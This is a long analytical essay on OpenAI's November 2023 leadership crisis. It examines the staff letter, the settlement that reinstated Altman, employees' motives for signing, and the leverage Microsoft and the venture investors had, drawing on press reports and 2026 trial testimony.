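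Murati's name came first on the employees' letter. Altman had asked her by text if it was time to send it to the board. Murati thought it "wouldn't matter", since the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep AGI out of Altman's hands. A draft probably existed before Shear's appointment, with the complaint about Murati's replacement and the reference to Microsoft added afterwards. The letter was therefore partly an organised move in the negotiations, though the people who signed it may still have been sincere.

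Murati's prediction about the directors was wrong, or at least stopped being right within two days. The letter had no legal force, but it replaced the rumours of Friday and Saturday with a list of names.

Sutskever was among the signatories, and he also apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal. The first clear evidence that he had changed sides is from Monday, though some press reports had placed him on Altman's side as early as Sunday. Murati cited his signature to Scott as a reason to think that the board would resign this time.

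Sutskever testified at the trial that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). According to his deposition, OpenAI's executives told the directors after the dismissal that the company would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. He also denied worrying about losing his own stake in OpenAI. When he testified, he still thought the complaints in his memo reflected his honest view at the time, so he seems to have changed his mind more about the consequences of the dismissal than about Altman.

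Sutskever's signature did not legally change the board's decision, since the other three directors could still outvote him. They could also have removed him by written consent, as the four of them had removed Altman and Brockman. They did not, and removing him would not have helped them with the staff.

Late on Monday, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote to employees that the company was in "intense discussions" to unify them. Managers were in touch with Altman, Shear and the board, who were "not prepared to give us a final response this evening", Money Central reported. By then, managers were acting as go-betweens for the board they were supposed to answer to and a former chief executive who held no position at the company.

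### The settlement of 21 November

On Tuesday morning the two sides were discussing a board of five. Shear, whom the directors had chosen to replace Altman, was talking to them and helping to arrange Altman's return. Nadella asked Altman whether the plan was still for a board of Summers, another person whose name does not appear in the public version of the texts, and "you three". That phrase presumably included Altman, so he might still have expected a seat.

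The final plan was for a smaller board without Altman. GeekWire reports that the parties agreed on its outline in the evening, but Altman's message thanking Microsoft's executives is timestamped 2:38pm. If that is California time, they had the outline by mid-afternoon. OpenAI announced the deal late that night, when it was already Wednesday on the east coast, so some accounts date Altman's return to 21 November and others to 22 November.

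The settlement had these terms:

- The board would have three members: Taylor, as chair, Summers and D'Angelo, the only previous director to stay.
- Altman would return as chief executive. Neither he nor Brockman would return to the board, although Brockman would come back to the company.
- There would be an outside investigation of the events that led to the dismissal. The new board later hired WilmerHale to carry it out.

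OpenAI described this as an agreement in principle, so the formal resignations and appointments may have followed a little later. Only the existing directors could make these changes, and with all four voting, three had to agree. Even if Altman could count on both Sutskever and D'Angelo, he still needed Toner's or McCauley's vote, or their resignations.

That gave the directors something to bargain with, and they got more than the staff letter had offered. They reversed the dismissal, and three of the four lost their seats. In return, D'Angelo stayed on, so someone who knew the reasons for the dismissal would help choose later directors. They also kept Altman and Brockman off the board and secured an outside investigation.

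Altman gave up his board seat and Brockman's, and dropped his demand that every director who had voted against him leave. Press reports that weekend said he had asked the board to clear him of wrongdoing before he came back, but he returned with the question unresolved. He also accepted Summers, although Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned him that his future would then depend on someone "so mercurial". Altman told Microsoft executives that the arrangement was "bullshit but i want to save this".

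Altman returned with less formal authority than he had held on 16 November, when he was both chief executive and one of six directors. Any two of the three directors on the new board could dismiss him, and he had no vote. This lasted less than four months. In March 2024, after WilmerHale had finished its investigation, Altman rejoined the board and three new directors were added.

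## Why did nearly all the staff side with Altman?

In their letter of 20 November 2023, OpenAI's staff wrote much more about the directors than about Altman. They objected to how the board had dismissed him, complained that the directors had given no written evidence for their allegations, and called them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They did not argue that he had been candid with the board. In an extract published in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, they wrote that OpenAI's managers had worked with the directors "around the clock" and had advised them to resign, as the "most stabilizing path forward".

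Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced the closing paragraph of the staff's letter, in which they promised to leave "imminently" but also wrote that they "may choose to resign", so an employee could sign without feeling bound to go. The threat was still credible because Microsoft had assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them.

### How the count reached 745

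Around 500 people had signed the letter when it became public on Monday morning, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The first reports agreed on the number of signatures but not on the size of the staff. Fortune (2023) gave a staff of 700, which would make the first 500 signers about 71% of the company. CBS News' *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to quit unless Sam Altman is reinstated* gave roughly 770, which would make them 65%. The figure of 700 must be wrong, since the number of signatures soon exceeded it.

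Most of the other figures were counted while the list was still growing. Silicon Republic found 599 names on a published copy, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725, and Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported more than 737. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) cited people with direct knowledge who put the number at 747 by the end of Monday. The usual figure of 745 is therefore probably a count from late Monday, not the final total.

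The 25 or so people who did not sign may not have been typical of the staff. "Language models can explain neurons in language models", a 2023 OpenAI paper, had nine authors who still worked at the company. Some readers at the time looked for their names among the published signatures and found that only five had signed by the time about 90% of all staff had. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the other four could have signed later, but some safety researchers may have been slower to sign than their colleagues.

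### Loyalty, the mission and the directors' silence

Many employees wanted Altman back before the letter became public. On Saturday night most of them, including Murati, publicly declared support for Altman and Brockman in what the newsletter SemiAnalysis called "the night of a hundred hearts". The directors had not yet appointed Shear, and Microsoft had not yet announced any jobs, so neither event can explain this support.

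However, posting a heart took little effort, and employees did it where their colleagues and Altman could see. Some of the support may also have been organised. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup". Her account was secondhand, but two founders who wanted their jobs back probably did call people.

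Loyalty to colleagues may have mattered as much as loyalty to Altman. Several employees posted the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which doesn't mention him. Staff have also acted together against a leader, as *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports, based on internal Slack messages.

Belief in OpenAI's mission was a common reason for working there. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety there when the board dismissed Altman, testified that the mission had attracted her. Fortune (2023) reported that employees had also signed an undertaking that OpenAI's charter "always comes first". But employees who believed in the mission could still take either side. The directors defended the dismissal as necessary for the mission, and the staff accused them of undermining it.

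Employees who cared about the mission had to decide whether it depended on OpenAI's survival. The letter probably influenced their decision by repeating the remark, which Sutskever attributed to Toner, that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This could be a correct statement of a charity's duties. But to people who had spent years building OpenAI because they thought it was the best way to make AGI go well, it must have sounded as if the directors were willing to throw their work away.

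Some employees who were equally committed to the mission may have thought the old board was good for it. Campbell was concerned that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. Belief in the mission therefore better explains why employees cared so much about the outcome than why nearly all of them signed.

The directors gave the staff little reason to take their side. According to SemiAnalysis, they did not explain the dismissal even inside the company. Murati, who knew more about the complaints than almost anyone, testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

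Sutskever had written a 52-page memo about Altman, but he sent it to the three outside directors by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. The directors' case was also hard to summarise. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Employees who had never seen the examples could not judge whether the pattern was real.

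By staying silent, the directors probably lost support among people they might have persuaded. But their silence cannot be a complete explanation, since employees who are merely puzzled by a decision do not usually threaten to resign. The staff also needed a reason to think the decision would harm them or something they cared about.

### What staff stood to lose in the share sale

Many employees had a large financial interest in Altman's return. OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of its future profits, up to a cap. In 2023 there were no profits to share, so a unit was worth whatever an investor would pay. Employees could not sell without the company's consent, so they depended on tender offers, organised sales where staff and early holders can sell their stakes to investors. OpenAI had held several under Altman, and its valuation had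 tripled.

When the board dismissed Altman, the venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading another tender offer, to buy staff units at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and the investors had not yet sent the money. Fortune (2023) described the deal as "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported more cautiously that Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that he would return, but that the plans could be in jeopardy if he did not. In either case, employees had good reason to link their payout to his job.

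To illustrate the potential losses with invented numbers, suppose an employee has $1 million of vested units and $1 million of unvested units at the offer price. The employee plans to sell $500,000 worth in December.

- If only the sale fails, the employee keeps all the units but does not get the $500,000 in cash.
- If OpenAI survives but investors now value it at half as much, the units are worth $1 million instead of $2 million, and there may be no buyer for them.
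- If most of the staff leave and the business collapses, the units are worth almost nothing.
- If the employee resigns, the Aestas agreement's rules for leavers can cost the employee the unvested half, and perhaps the vested half too, even if OpenAI recovers.

This employee does best if everybody threatens to leave, the board gives way, and nobody has to go, because signing the letter could help rescue the sale, while resigning could cost the employee a great deal.

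There is little public evidence about individual holdings, but the amounts were probably large for people who had joined early. Joshua Achiam, who was already at OpenAI in February 2018, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI's valuation was by then $852 billion, about ten times the 2023 figure, which suggests his stake was worth roughly $5 million in 2023. This estimate is crude because it ignores any units he received or sold in between, and the issue of new shares to investors. It also doesn't show whether money influenced him in 2023.

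Toner has stressed the financial motive. Quartz reported that she said in a May 2024 interview that employees stood to make a lot of money from a tender offer a few months after the removal. Thrive's offer continued after Altman came back, perhaps later than first planned, which would explain why her timing differs from the December date.

But the sale can't explain all the signatures. People who had joined within the past year had no vested units, so they would normally have had nothing to sell in December. If there were 200 of them (an invented figure, though OpenAI had been hiring quickly), at least 175 must have signed, because only about 25 people in the whole company did not. They might have worried about the value of their unvested units, but not about missing the December payout.

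People also sometimes act against their financial interest. In 2025, twelve former employees, including Markov and Campbell, tried to submit arguments to the court in Musk's lawsuit. Markov told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. These twelve were unusual, since they had left the company and most had worked on safety or policy. Money was probably an important motive for many of the signatories, but the letter doesn't show how many would have refused to sign without a financial motive.

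### Fear of Altman and fear of collapse

In the same interview, Toner gave another reason that she thought the press had neglected, "how scared people are to go against Sam". She said employees had seen Altman retaliate against them and others for past criticism.

Some evidence from before the dismissal supports this explanation. Sutskever's memo included a section on "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback, and he testified that he kept the memo from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". But Sutskever got most of his material from Murati, so the memo is not independent evidence of how ordinary researchers felt. Toner also had an obvious interest in an explanation that made the staff's support for Altman look less than voluntary.

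On Friday evening Altman had no power over anybody's job at OpenAI. Fear of retaliation would have become a stronger reason to sign as it became more likely that he would return, or would run a Microsoft subsidiary employing most of the staff. By late Monday few employees had not signed, and colleagues could identify them by checking the names. Fear may therefore explain some of the last 200 signatures better than the first 500.

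There is stronger evidence that people feared the company would collapse. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she worried about it "completely blowing up". Sutskever's testimony about why he signed the letter suggests the same fear.

Toner disagreed with Murati and Sutskever about much else, but she also thought fear of the company's collapse had influenced the staff. Entrepreneur reported that, when asked why 95% of them wanted Altman back, she said employees could have been told that either he returned or the company would be destroyed. She seems to have regarded this as a misleading choice, whereas Murati and Sutskever described the danger as real. Fear of collapse is probably the best supported of the proposed motives, since witnesses on both sides of the dispute mention it. But Murati and Sutskever were senior executives who had watched the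 negotiations from inside, and a junior engineer might have signed for different reasons.

The danger of collapse also depended on the staff themselves, because OpenAI could survive without Altman only if most of them stayed. Each new signature made a mass departure look more likely, which lowered the expected value of everyone's units and gave employees who had not yet signed more reason to do so.

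### How signing can spread

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled situations like this by giving each person a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero signs a letter without waiting for anybody, while someone with a threshold of 50 signs only after seeing 50 other names. The threshold reflects everything that matters to the person, including money, friendships, the fear of standing out and opinions about the dismissal.

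The following example compares two companies with 100 employees each. All the numbers are invented.

| Signatures a person must see before signing | People in company A | People in company B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 15 | 16 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Never signs | 5 | 5 |

In company A, ten people sign the letter at once. Another 15 sign when they see those ten names, which makes 25 signatures. Then 25 more people join, which makes 50, and seeing that many persuades another 45, so 95 of the 100 staff sign.

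Company B differs by one person, who waits to see ten names instead of signing immediately. Nine people sign, but nobody else will join until there are ten, so the letter stays at nine signatures.

Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. Once n people have signed, F(n) people are willing to have their names on the letter, and signing stops when F(n) equals n. In company A, F(0) is 10, F(10) is 25, F(25) is 50 and F(50) is 95. F(95) is also 95, so signing stops there. In company B, F(0) and F(9) are both 9, so signing stops at 9.

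Staff at the two companies hold almost identical opinions, but one board receives a near-unanimous letter and the other a complaint from nine people. Even at company A, the count would have stopped at 24 if one of the 15 people in the second group had been on a long flight that day. Real employees don't have such exact thresholds, and organisers can talk to people one at a time to get past a gap, so real outcomes should depend less on a single person. Still, the example shows why Sutskever's failure to foresee the staff's reaction was less foolish than it looks, since a private survey of company A would have found only ten people ready to sign on their own.

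An OpenAI employee's best choice about signing the letter probably depended on what the others did. If only ten people signed, they risked their careers for very little, but if 700 signed, the board could hardly punish them. Game theorists call this a coordination game. It can end with almost nobody signing or almost everybody signing, and in either case few people would gain by changing their own choice. Some observers compared the letter to a prisoner's dilemma, but the comparison is not quite right, because in a prisoner's dilemma each person does best by acting selfishly whatever the others do.

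Several events at OpenAI probably lowered people's thresholds for signing. The hearts on Saturday night let employees see how many colleagues supported Altman before they had to decide whether to sign a letter. With Murati's name at the top, they could see that signing would not put them at odds with their managers. Microsoft's offer reduced the risk of ending up without a job.

The growth from about 500 names to 747 on Monday fits the threshold model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, in which nearly everyone already agreed with the letter and some people woke up later than others. The public counts are not enough to distinguish the two explanations, partly because they begin at around 500. The most useful information would be about the first few dozen signatures, added before the press saw the letter, and how many names each person had seen when deciding to sign.

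### What a signature is evidence of

A near-unanimous letter shows that the staff could act together, but not that each signatory thought the dismissal was wrong. In company A, 85 of the 95 signatories would not have signed alone. Some may have agreed with every word but lacked the courage to sign first, and others may have had no opinion about the chief executive.

OpenAI's two best-known signatories show that people could sign without having full confidence in Altman. Sutskever signed without having clearly changed his mind about him. Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive, but she testified that he was "creating chaos" and that he told different people opposite things. If the directors had asked the staff whether Altman was always honest with his colleagues, neither could have been counted as supporting him.

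The letter is also weak evidence of how many people would have left, because signing it did not require anyone to give up their job or equity. Some employees had already resigned by Monday, so the threat had some substance, but the rest never had to decide. If Altman had stayed at Microsoft, each of them would have had to compare a new contract with the units they were giving up, and some would surely have stayed at OpenAI or gone to another company. But even if only half of the signatories had left, OpenAI would have lost more than 370 people.

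By May 2024, the staff's unity looked like a distant memory, according to *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024). Employees may have changed their minds in those six months, so this does not prove that they had doubts when they signed. But it would be unsurprising if many of them had agreed only that OpenAI should survive the week.

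## How much did Microsoft and other investors decide?

The staff's threat to leave OpenAI depended partly on Microsoft, whose job offer made a mass departure easier. Microsoft could not stop the directors from dismissing Altman or order them to take him back, but its executives told Altman which new directors they liked and which they opposed. OpenAI's venture capital investors also campaigned for his return, but they had less to offer or withhold.

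An outside company can influence a decision like this by blocking it, by strengthening somebody else's exit threat, or by screening the people who take over. An exit threat is a threat to leave and take people, money or computing power that the organisation needs, and it works only if the other side believes it. Evidence of one kind of influence isn't evidence of the others. For example, a company might have a say over new directors without having been able to block the chief executive's removal.

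Microsoft did not block the dismissal, which it heard about minutes before Altman did. Nadella testified that a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He initially accepted the decision in public, saying in a statement published on the Friday that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira [Murati] and the team" (Microsoft, 2023).

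Microsoft then supported Altman's efforts to return, but on Sunday the directors appointed Shear. The Irish Times reported that staff and investors had still not changed the directors' minds by the end of Monday. Microsoft probably would not have needed to wait so long if it had been able to overrule them.

### The offer to hire OpenAI's staff

Microsoft started preparing to take in Altman's team on Saturday 18 November. Nadella texted Altman that morning to say he had "one idea". By the evening he had sent Altman a message from Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, about a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (for Responsible Artificial Intelligence). The legal work was complete, and Microsoft could file the papers when the Washington Secretary of State's office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed",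 and Altman, according to GeekWire, replied "kk".

Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and unvested equity. That is about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although senior people would presumably have received far more than recent recruits. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion at the trial. The lower figure may have been an estimate and the higher one a limit.

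Either figure was about twice the $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. But Microsoft also had a large potential return to protect. In a January 2023 memo to its board, Smith had projected a $92 billion return on the investment, GeekWire reported from the trial. Nadella confirmed the projection but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

Nadella announced shortly before midnight on Sunday that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, but he did not promise a job to every OpenAI employee. According to the CMA, Microsoft publicly confirmed at 6:31am on Tuesday, in a post by Scott on X, that it would hire any OpenAI employee. The staff had already cited such an assurance in Monday's letter, so Microsoft had presumably given it to them privately.

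The offer was serious, but it had not yet led to signed contracts. Altman wrote on Tuesday that he had "decided to join msft on sun evening". Yet when an interviewer asked Nadella on Monday whether Altman was technically a Microsoft employee, Nadella avoided the question (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*). It is unclear whether any ordinary employee had a written offer.

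Even so, Microsoft had greatly improved the staff's outside option, meaning what they could do if they left OpenAI. Without Microsoft's offer, an employee with $1 million of unvested units who resigned would have lost that $1 million, had to find a new job and probably worked with different people. If Microsoft kept its promise, the employee could recover the $1 million and keep working with the same colleagues under Altman. Microsoft also had the computing power and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the team could have continued much of its existing work.

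Opposition to the board was already widespread before Microsoft announced any jobs. Employees also had other places to go. Fortune reported that Vinod Khosla, whose firm Khosla Ventures had invested in OpenAI, indicated on Twitter that he was prepared to fund a new company led by Altman and Brockman. Many employees might therefore have left even without Microsoft's offer, though probably more slowly and to several different employers.

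The CMA concluded that Altman "may not have been reinstated" without Microsoft's active support. But it found that OpenAI's own staff and executives had organised the letter, and it called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The CMA's findings are better evidence than the press reports from that weekend because it examined internal documents from both companies. But they don't establish how many people would have signed if Microsoft had stayed silent.

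Nadella preferred not to use the new subsidiary. He said in his deposition that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to "go to our competition". At the trial he said he had wanted to keep them from going to Google, Musk's xAI or a new company founded by Altman.

The offer helped Microsoft whichever way the directors decided. If they refused to bring Altman back, Microsoft had a good chance of getting the staff. If they reinstated him, it kept a working partner and did not have to spend $25 billion. Microsoft could therefore put pressure on the directors without bluffing, and it may not have thought of the offer mainly as pressure.

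### Could Microsoft have carried on alone?

Microsoft also told its customers that they would not lose their AI services. In Friday's statement, Nadella said Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and "full access to everything we need" to carry out its plans. He went further in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, saying of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them".

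Musk's lead counsel, Molo, asked Nadella about this remark at the trial as possible evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology. He said that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had its position in the AI the two companies were developing: "It all just doesn't disappear." Windows Central reported that he also faced questions about a remark that it wouldn't matter if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow.

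Nadella's explanation is plausible, since he needed to reassure customers who had built products on OpenAI's models. A company doesn't need to control its partner to survive the partner's collapse. But the remark still matters for the balance of power. If Microsoft's products had been about to stop working, Microsoft might have had to help the directors keep OpenAI running under almost any chief executive. Because it had rights to the existing models, it could support Altman and wait.

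Microsoft could not have waited indefinitely. Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI and "taking a massive dependency" on it. Microsoft could keep selling the current models, but it needed either OpenAI or many of OpenAI's employees to develop better ones. Its assurance to customers was therefore much more convincing once it had a plan to hire those employees.

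### The texts about new directors

On Tuesday 21 November, while negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. Many names were redacted in the first public version of the messages, but an unredacted version came out with Nadella's testimony on 11 May 2026. GeekWire identified the people named below.

| Person | Background | Who suggested them | Microsoft executives' response | Joined the board? |
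|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former chief executive of Google Cloud | Probably Altman | Nadella objected; Scott wrote "strong, strong no" | No |
| Bing Gordon | Amazon director for 14 years | Scott | Nadella objected | No |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | Favourable | Yes, in March 2024 |
| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella | Favourable | No |
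| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney-ABC president and a Netflix director | Smith | Favourable | No |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former chief marketing officer of Netflix | Smith | Favourable | No |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Unclear | Favourable | No |
| Lawrence Summers | Former US Treasury secretary | Already in Altman's plan | Smith thought the choice too risky | Yes, in November 2023 |

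Scott also listed six other people, including Jeff Weiner, the former head of LinkedIn, and Emilie Choi, the president of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He then jokingly offered to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, and Nadella responded with a thumbs down.

Nadella testified that he opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI. This is an ordinary objection, since a director with ties to Google or Amazon might learn about Microsoft's confidential plans. But it also meant that Microsoft was trying to influence the choice of a charity's directors for its own business reasons.

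One of Musk's lawyers asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity" so that OpenAI did not "blow up". His concern was reasonable after the previous four days, but the directors of a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission also had to consider what its technology might do to everyone else. Microsoft's executives seem to have given this question much less attention in these messages.

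Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed how much influence Microsoft had over the nonprofit's board despite having no formal role in it. GeekWire had earlier described the discussion as "something closer to a shadow veto". The best evidence for this view is that Altman asked whether proposed board members would be acceptable. Nadella wrote back "No" about one of them. That person was probably Greene, because Gordon, the other candidate Nadella opposed, was Scott's idea. When Altman proposed the final board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, he asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?"

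Nadella, by contrast, testified that Altman and others inside OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored those views. When a lawyer asked what options Microsoft would have had if OpenAI had ignored its recommendations, he answered "None", according to The American Bazaar.

The choice of directors mostly supports Nadella. Lopatto, covering the trial, reported that Microsoft put forward 14 names and that only Desmond-Hellmann ever joined the board. The names in GeekWire's account add up to 14 only if they include Greene, whom Microsoft opposed, and Scott, who named himself as a joke, so Microsoft probably made slightly fewer serious suggestions. None of the people it suggested joined the first new board. Summers and Taylor did, but Smith had called Summers "too risky", and the staff's letter had already suggested Taylor. Desmond-Hellmann joined four months later,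 and the new directors may have had their own reasons for choosing her.

Microsoft had a little more influence than Nadella implied when he answered that it could have done nothing. It had no formal power over the appointments, but Altman's alternative job was at Microsoft, and he would depend on it for computing if he returned to OpenAI. So he had good reasons to avoid candidates Microsoft disliked. Microsoft could influence which names he took to the directors, though it couldn't make the directors accept them.

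Some evidence suggests that Microsoft screened the new directors, but the screening was informal and incomplete. The screening may have kept Greene off the board, though she might not have been chosen anyway. The CMA found that Microsoft was consulted indirectly, through Altman, and that its role was "not decisive". The CMA removed part of its reasoning from the public version, so outsiders cannot fully check this finding.

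### Did Microsoft demand Altman's return?

McCauley said in her deposition that she and the other directors spoke with Nadella after dismissing Altman. As far as she could remember, he wanted everything put back the way it was. The directors disagreed, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. At the trial, Nadella said he had never demanded that they reinstate Altman.

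McCauley and Nadella can both be telling the truth, since she described what he wanted and he denied making a demand. A stated wish from the largest investor can still put pressure on directors, who may reasonably wonder what will happen if they refuse. But the directors did refuse, which suggests that Nadella's wishes alone were not enough to sway them.

McCauley's testimony is slightly harder to reconcile with the CMA's account. The CMA found only a very limited number of direct contacts, between one Microsoft executive and one director, while McCauley remembered a discussion with several directors. Nadella also testified that he had talked to board members and could not get clear answers about why they had acted. The CMA cited Microsoft's internal documents for its finding, and these may not mention every phone call. There were probably a few more conversations than the CMA found, but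 Altman and OpenAI's executives did most of the negotiating.

Microsoft also let its wishes be known through the press. On Monday, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* cited people familiar with the company's thinking, who said it would accept Altman's return if the current board resigned and OpenAI changed its governance to prevent another such upheaval. Nadella was milder in public, but he told an interviewer that "surprises are bad" and that Microsoft would "definitely want some governance changes".

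Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. D'Angelo kept his seat, and the new board could still dismiss Altman without asking Microsoft. Nadella nevertheless welcomed the settlement as "a first essential step". Microsoft may have cared more about getting Altman and a stable company back than about the exact terms. In December 2023 it gained the right to send a nonvoting observer to the nonprofit's board, which it gave up in July 2024.

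Under the CMA's legal categories, a company has "material influence" over another if it can affect the other's policy, for example by vetoing proposals, and "de facto control" only if it can determine that policy. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA found that this influence was strong but fell short of control.

That finding does not completely settle who had power in November 2023. The CMA was examining OpenAI's commercial policy, and it decided in March 2025, after OpenAI had found other investors and more sources of computing power. The companies' statements also call for some caution. OpenAI initially told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence, but later gave the CMA examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. By then OpenAI wanted to restructure and was negotiating with Microsoft, so it had more reason to complain.

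Still, the evidence from the five days suggests that Microsoft had influence rather than control. Musk's lawyer argued that Nadella played a role in getting Altman his job back, according to The New York Times, quoted in *Trial update* (Vogel, 2026). Nadella almost certainly did play a role, but Microsoft failed to get its way on Saturday, Sunday or Monday, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that it controlled the nonprofit without a board seat.

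### Thrive Capital, Sequoia and Tiger Global

The venture capital investors wanted Altman back at least as much as Microsoft did, but Fortune (2023) judged during the weekend that Microsoft had far more leverage than any of OpenAI's other backers. Most of the venture firms had bought their stakes in a $300 million tender offer in April 2023, which valued OpenAI at $29 billion. *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reports that they received a share of future profits but "no actual control".

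Thrive Capital, Joshua Kushner's New York firm, was the largest of these investors, having put in nearly $130 million in early 2023 (Shontell, 2023, *The rise of Joshua Kushner*). After the dismissal, Thrive worked to reinstate Altman and discussed this with Microsoft. Tiger Global, another investment firm, joined the campaign. Sequoia Capital was also in contact with Altman. *OpenAI Investors Trying To Reinstate Sam Altman As CEO* (IBTimes UK) reported that a source had told CNBC that Sequoia would support whatever he and Brockman chose to do. Sequoia may therefore have been willing to follow them to a new company.

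Some investors overestimated their power. Today in the Markets reported that their options included removing the nonprofit's board, and that one leading investor was confident this would happen before the weekend ended. But the investors had no votes to remove anyone, and the weekend ended with Shear's appointment.

Thrive could withhold money because it had not yet paid for the staff units in its tender offer. It made clear to OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect what Thrive did next, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Investors Press Company's Board To Bring Back Sam Altman As CEO*. Thrive had an ordinary commercial reason for this, because a buyer in a tender offer is among the last to recover any money if the company collapses.

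OpenAI could still have paid its salaries and computing bills without Thrive's money, which was not meant for the company itself. The staff would have lost most immediately, so Thrive's leverage over the directors worked mainly by giving the staff another reason to want Altman back.

Kushner does not seem to have pressed this point with OpenAI's managers. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, phoned him within an hour of learning about the dismissal, and recalled that Kushner asked how he could help, not about Thrive's investment. They then "spoke around the clock" for five days, Shontell wrote. Lightcap gave this account after the crisis had ended well for both of them, so it is a friendly one. But Kushner could have been genuinely kind to Lightcap while his firm held on to its money.

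No public evidence suggests that OpenAI was waiting for a separate payment from Sequoia or Tiger Global. The two firms could have refused to invest in later rounds, which would have hurt a company that needed enormous sums to develop AGI. But that would have taken months or years to have its full effect, while the staff were threatening to leave immediately.

Microsoft's job offer left the venture investors worse off. Until Sunday night, they could hope that Altman would either return to OpenAI or found a new company they could invest in. If he and the staff joined Microsoft, the investors would own part of a company with few employees and have no stake in the group's new work. Fortune called the venture firms "perhaps the biggest current losers" from the move. Microsoft and the other investors all wanted Altman to return to OpenAI, but only Microsoft had a good alternative if he didn't.

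Some investors considered a broader plan to make the directors' position "untenable". According to a Forbes report quoted in *More on the pressure for OpenAI's board to restore Sam Altman* (2023), the plan would have combined a mass revolt by senior researchers with a lawsuit and the withholding of Microsoft's cloud computing credits. The staff did revolt, but the CMA's findings suggest people inside OpenAI organised this themselves.

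There is no public evidence that Microsoft withheld computing or explicitly threatened to do so. In his statement on Sunday night, Nadella said Microsoft remained committed to the partnership and looked forward to working with Shear. But the CMA found that supplying OpenAI's computing gave Microsoft a way to exert "significant pressure", so the directors may have worried about losing computing even if nobody mentioned it. This possible threat is much less well documented than the job offer.

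The lawsuit was also only a possibility. Carrier Management (2023), citing Reuters, reported that investors were taking legal advice by Monday because they feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars. Mathews's sources thought several firms would help pay for a case, but it was unclear what the investors would accuse the directors of. The investors would also have had to explain why OpenAI's warnings that it might never make a profit did not apply to them.

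Khosla told Bloomberg that there would be "a smooth path" if D'Angelo changed sides, as Sutskever had, and "a multi-month legal battle" if he did not. The prospect of a lawsuit may have worried the directors, but if the staff had left that week, a case lasting months would probably have ended too late to save the investors' money.

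## Why did the legal right to dismiss not settle the matter?

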